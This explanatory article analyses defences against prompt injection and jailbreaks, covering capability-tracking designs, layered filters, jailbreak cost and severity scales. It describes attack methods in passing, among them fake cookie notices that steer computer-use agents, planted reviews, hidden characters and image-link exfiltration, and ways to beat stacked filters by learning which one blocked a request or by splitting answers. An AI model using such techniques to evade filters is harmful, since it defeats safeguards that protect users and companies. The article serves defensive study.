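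Other attacks can succeed without breaking the policy, even when it works as intended. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the user asked the assistant to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The assistant booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. The benchmark is arguably too strict, since showing a user a public review breaks no sensible rule. Still, a user who had asked for advice might have chosen the attacker's hotel, even though every label was correct. CaMeL and FIDES ran into the same case. *The LLMbda Calculus* takes the agreement between several independent systems as a sign that this is a limit of the whole approach.

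The problem is worse for agents that use a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes making an agent act outside its plan from feeding it false data so that it takes a harmful branch of the plan. For example, a sensible plan may include closing any cookie notice that appears. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it, which opens the attacker's website. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and its meaning depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against such attacks will be probabilistic, so this part of the system has the same difficulties as learned filters.

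When a decision can't be made in code, the user has to make it, and people who are asked many such questions tend to stop reading them. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. A careful reader can also be fooled, because a draft reply could contain private information in characters that the screen doesn't display, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note.

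CaMeL also needs people to write its policies and keep them up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among its weaknesses. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes for well-chosen defaults, which also made SQL injection less common on websites.

### Why jailbreaks are different

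The designs described so far depend on code that can tell the user's words from a stranger's. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, but CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks.

Suppose somebody asks the assistant how to make a poison. The plan has one step, which is to answer the question. No data comes from a stranger, and the answer goes to the person who asked. Every label is correct, and the plan satisfies every policy about recipients. But the company wants to forbid the answer because of its meaning.

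Code can easily check whether an answer contains a certain string or goes to a certain address. To check whether an answer explains how to make a poison, code would need a definition of such explanations in terms of characters, but a model can give the same explanation in any language and in countless wordings. It can also spread the explanation over several answers that are harmless on their own. The reworded access token posed the same problem on a small scale, though there the developer knew exactly what the secret was. In practice, the developer needs a learned filter or a person to judge what an answer means.

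A company can still get a guarantee by giving up most of what the model can say. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's chatbot that should talk only about furniture. A learned filter can check the topic, but an attacker may get past it by combining a question about sofas with one about something else. A stricter design matches each message to a list of approved requests and carries out the corresponding action. If employees wrote all the possible replies, no message can make the chatbot explain how to make a poison, but the chatbot also can't help a customer whose question nobody foresaw.

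Ordinary code can also control who may use a model such as Mythos 5, because a login system doesn't have to judge the model's answers. This limits the number of potential attackers, but it doesn't stop an approved user from asking for something harmful.

### In use by late 2026

Companies have adopted parts of this approach, such as OpenAI's index of public web addresses and its Lockdown Mode. These cover much less than CaMeL does because they don't track who each piece of data came from.

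For other actions, companies still rely heavily on approvals. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues listed OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot among the products that ask for human confirmation. Copilot in Microsoft's code editor could read files by itself but needed the user's approval for other actions. Unlike CaMeL, Claude Code's auto mode later gave many of these decisions to a learned filter.

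The published results for CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia come from benchmarks, and give little evidence that complete designs of this kind are common in products. Commercial use may grow, since Microsoft's researchers have released code for FIDES with a tutorial, and Ilia Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, now works at AI Sequrity Company. In October 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which he co-wrote, still described prompt injection as a major obstacle to deploying agents safely. A developer who wants a general email assistant today will probably have to combine a few fixed limits with a filter that sometimes fails.

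## Is a defence that works 99% of the time worth having?

Suppose the developer of the email assistant has set fixed limits wherever she can, and then adds a learned filter that blocks 99% of planted emails in a fair test. An attacker who can keep trying will probably beat it eventually. The people who build such filters know this, but they say an imperfect filter is still useful because it stops people who have merely copied a jailbreak from the internet and makes attacks harder for everyone else. Each blocked attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attacker and ban him.

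### Making attacks expensive

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) work on a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, they argue that an attacker with enough resources can defeat any system, so the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, preferably much more.

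If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker pays an average of *c*/*p* per success. At one cent per attempt, a filter that stops 99% of attempts raises the price of a success from one cent to one dollar. That might deter someone who wants a rude poem, but not someone who wants a company's contracts. Even a filter that stops 99.99% of attempts raises the price to only $100. A filter can also raise *c* by forcing the attacker to write something new each time, which probably matters more than reducing *p*.

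In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged that most models were still easy to jailbreak, but they expected repeated rounds of attack and repair to help. They thought prompt injection would eventually be largely contained, as layers of defence have largely contained the buffer overflow, a memory bug that plagued software in the early 2000s.

By July 2026, the cost of jailbreaking some models had risen a great deal. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes 1,500 attacks that the non-profit assembled from published techniques and ran against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6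 Sol with the same search, so it puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

That is the price of FAR.AI's method, and a better attacker might pay less. UK AISI's automated attack beat an earlier set of Anthropic's filters for about $330 in queries, not counting the skilled work of developing the attack. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

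A jailbreaker can also take his request to another company's model, as FAR.AI stresses. Fable 5's filters can keep him from getting help that only Fable 5 can give, but not help he can get from Grok for $58. With prompt injection, an attacker who wants a particular person's email has to get past the defences of the assistant she uses, but if anybody's email will do, he can look for people with weaker assistants.

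### Noticing the attacker

Suppose a company closes an account after ten blocked attempts. If its filter stops 80% of attempts, the formula for repeated attempts gives an attacker an 89% chance of succeeding before the account closes. If the filter stops 99%, the chance is about 10%. So a filter that would eventually fail against unlimited attempts can be quite useful when the company closes accounts after repeated blocked attempts.

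Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). It included only bans with enough detail to study. About two thirds of the account holders had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, so many of them seem to have received some help before the ban. The 832 accounts also don't show how many others Anthropic missed.

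The study also complicates the claim about unskilled attackers. The least skilled used about 16 hacking techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, presumably because the model supplied much of the skill. A filter may still stop someone who knows nothing about jailbreaking, but once a working jailbreak is public, that person can copy it, at least until the company patches the filter.

### Three filters are not always better than one

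Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as several mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse. Three filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only one attack in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) if their misses were unrelated.

But suppose that some attacks, perhaps those in a language missing from everybody's training examples, get past all three filters. If these account for all of each filter's misses, one attack in a hundred still succeeds, and the second and third filters have added nothing. The cases in between are also much worse than one in a million:

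| Share of each filter's misses that all three have in common | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the filters share only a tenth of their misses, the failure rate is a thousand times higher than it would be if they were independent, and a fourth filter that misses the same inputs wouldn't lower it. The table assumes that the misses they don't share are unrelated.

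The developer can look for an overlap by collecting attacks that get past the first filter and measuring how many of them the second one misses. If it misses far more than 1%, the filters share a weakness. She can't easily confirm a failure rate of one in a million directly, because that would take about three million trials without a failure.

Unrelated weaknesses may not be enough either, if the attacker can tell which filter stopped him. Suppose he needs about 100 attempts to find a trick that beats each filter, and can combine his tricks in a single email. He then needs about 300 attempts to beat all three filters, instead of a million. A three-dial lock is easy to open for the same reason if each dial clicks at the right number. The developer can make this harder by giving the same response whichever filter blocked the email.

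Layers help more when they fail for different reasons. Microsoft (2025) divides defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the system contains an unpredictable model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but says that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem. So it uses a learned filter, Prompt Shields, to catch the injections it can, and tries to design its products so that any that get past the filter do no harm.

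For example, Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could extract data through the address of an image. Microsoft blocked this in code, and later blocked related leaks, such as those through certain untrusted links. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

Any blind spot that several filters share matters less with this arrangement, because a rule about links applies however the attack is worded. The filter is still useful against harm that the rules allow, such as a false meeting time in a summary. But a rule can be too narrow. EchoLeak, for example, got past both a filter and a defence that removed links.

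### The price of strictness

The developer could make her filter stricter, but most requests are harmless, and this has a large effect on the number of false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and the filter is wrong 1% of the time in each direction. Out of a million requests:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

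Only 99 of the 10,098 requests that the filter blocks are malicious. About 99% of the blocked requests are therefore harmless, even though the filter is right about 99% of all requests. A person who spent two minutes checking each blocked request would need about 337 hours.

The false alarms also make bans harder. Someone who sends 1,000 honest requests would set off about ten alarms, enough to lose her account under the rule above. A company therefore needs other evidence before it bans anyone, such as what the requests have in common.

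Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter misses only 0.1% of attacks instead of 1%, but blocks 5% of harmless requests. Per million requests, it stops 0.9 more attacks on average and blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than about 44,000 false alarms. That may well be true if the attack obtains help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but not if it is an injection that can only spoil a draft email.

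These numbers are invented, but developers face the same choice. CNAS says that to withstand the strongest recent attacks, developers often have to block harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A second filter can help here by checking only the requests that the first one flagged and releasing those it classifies as harmless. If it also misclassifies 1% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first filter's, 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. About half of the blocked requests are then malicious, but one more attack gets through. Anthropic's two-stage filters use a similar arrangement. The calculation is again too optimistic if both filters flag the same harmless requests, such as security newsletters that quote attacks.

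### Permissions granted because a filter is there

Schulhoff argues that filters don't protect their buyers and probably make them overconfident. The danger of overconfidence is clearest in what a user lets her assistant do.

Suppose 100 planted emails reach her assistant each year, and all of them would succeed without a filter. At first she has none, so she only lets the assistant write drafts. Each attack wastes a dollar's worth of her time, and she loses $100 a year. Then she buys a filter that stops 99% of attacks, and she trusts the assistant to send email by itself. One attack gets through and costs her $10,000. She is worse off unless the added convenience is worth more than the extra $9,900. A 99% filter increases the expected damage whenever she responds by granting permissions that make a successful attack more than 100 times as harmful.

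Schulhoff doesn't measure how often this happens. The temptation is real, because an assistant that rarely asks for approval, such as Claude Code in auto mode, is pleasant to use. Microsoft advises organisations to expect some injections to succeed, to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, and to remove those permissions after each use.

Schulhoff also denies that filters deter attackers. In live challenges he ran, people kept going even when a filter slowed them down. But they had joined to break AI systems, so their persistence is weak evidence that a criminal with easier targets would keep going too.

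He thinks most companies don't need a filter, because they have little to lose if their chatbot can't use tools or reach private data, and a user who wants harmful text can get it from another model. But he overlooks users who aren't attacking the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people can trigger harmful answers by accident, and consider this probably worse than the same answer given to someone who worked for it. A filter that misses 1% of the time suits these cases well, because these users aren't looking for ways past it.

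People who sell filters disagree with Schulhoff. *Three years later* (Zabihi, 2025) replies to Willison's 2022 post. Alan Zabihi runs Superagent, a company that sells such defences, and the article recommends its product. He grants that Willison was mostly right in 2022, when people relied on crude classifiers or asked a general-purpose model to screen for attacks. Since then, he writes, companies have started to train small models purely for defence, retraining them as new attacks appear and adapting them to each customer's normal traffic. He accepts that the result will never be 100% secure, but calls it "close enough to matter".

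Zabihi adds that nothing in traditional software has ever been 100% either. Willison refutes this with the example of parameterised queries. Zabihi gives no miss rate or false alarm rate, so readers can't tell what "close enough" means. Retraining should help against known attacks and close variants, but less against an attacker who adapts. Learning from customer traffic is risky if the attacker can send some of it.

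Some AI defences have still clearly improved. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in a tracker launched by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 prompt injection attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These results are for models, not for the kind of filter Zabihi sells, but they suggest that a developer can greatly reduce her risk by choosing a more resistant model, even if none offers a guarantee.

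### How much harm a bypass enables

A miss rate counts every success equally, although one jailbreak may produce a tutorial exercise and another a working attack on a power station. In July 2026, after suspending Fable 5 to comply with a US government order over a jailbreak that it considered minor, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

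1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
2. **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily he can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example when no quick repair exists, but they may not lower it.

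Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker couldn't have got that help elsewhere. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but reviewers could still have raised the level because so many companies used the software.

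If somebody used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The other three scores would no longer count, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The rating would differ only because the attacker's alternatives have changed, since the model behaves identically in both cases.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a public prompt which switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets the highest rating, CJS-4, while an SQL injection of the sort found in common tutorials gets the lowest, CJS-0.

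This is a sensible way to judge the 1% that a filter misses. Anthropic says that whatever gets past its July patch to Fable 5 is too vague to help an attacker. If that is right, the misses hardly matter. But if a single miss could be CJS-4, even a 99.9% success rate might be too low.

A problem with the moving baseline is that each company's failures look less serious the worse its competitors' safeguards are. When attackers can easily jailbreak a competitor's model, the same answer from Fable 5 gives them little that is new, so Anthropic's failure gets a lower score. That may correctly describe the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it could leave every company with a weak filter and the excuse that the others are no better. Anthropic also has an interest in the design, since its scale would presumably give a low score to the jailbreak that led to the suspension, because the company's tests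 found that weaker models could do the same things.

In June 2026 CNAS proposed a similar scale. It suggested that the US government ask how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can reproduce it, and whether it works only for a single message or throughout a long task. The government's response could range from requiring a patch to cutting off public access.

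The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later published a draft much like Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates jailbreaks on four criteria, each from zero to three, and also treats capability gain as the most important. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft in the meantime.

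### Where 99% is enough

Anthropic's scale doesn't help much with prompt injection, because an attacker can get an assistant to forward someone's email without learning anything about hacking. The harm from prompt injection depends on what the assistant can do, so the developer has to judge each use separately. The last column of the table below gives rough judgements for a filter that blocks 99% of attacks in a fair test.

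| Use | Worst result of one success | Can anyone undo it? | Attempts open to an attacker | Is 99% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot without tools or private data | An offensive or foolish answer | Mostly | Many | Yes |
| Programming assistant in a sealed environment | Ruined files | Yes, from a backup | Many | Yes |
| Email assistant that summarises and can't send anything out | A misleading summary | Usually, if the user checks the original | Unlimited and almost free | Usually |
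| Shopping agent with a bank card | Stolen money | Sometimes | Many | Only with a spending limit set in code |
| Email assistant that sends email by itself | A stranger reads confidential email | No | Unlimited and almost free | No, unless code restricts the recipients |
| Public model that can give expert help with a biological weapon | Mass deaths | No | Limited by bans, though he may open new accounts | No |

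The two email assistants may use the same model and the same filter. If each receives 1,000 different planted emails in a year, about ten will succeed. One user gets ten misleading summaries, which may annoy her, while the other may have confidential email leaked ten times. With a filter that misses a tenth as many, the second user would still have about one leak a year. Removing the assistant's permission to send email would prevent all the leaks, if code also blocks less obvious ways for data to get out, such as links and images.

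For the shopping agent, the number of attempts matters more. If code limits each purchase to $50, ten successful attacks cost at most $500, which the owner might accept for the convenience. But if an attacker can repeat a successful trick a thousand times, the owner could lose $50,000, so the code should also limit total spending. CaMeL's policies could enforce that limit, as could a much simpler rule at the bank.

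In the biological weapon case, no rule in ordinary code can recognise every dangerous answer, so the company can't replace the filter with one that is guaranteed to work. It can make the filter stricter, which would block more biologists with legitimate questions, and watch for suspicious accounts. It can also offer the model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, or not offer it at all. If the company has already released the model, removing a 99% filter would make things worse. Before release, it has to consider how many people are likely to try to get past the filter and how much harm a single success could do.
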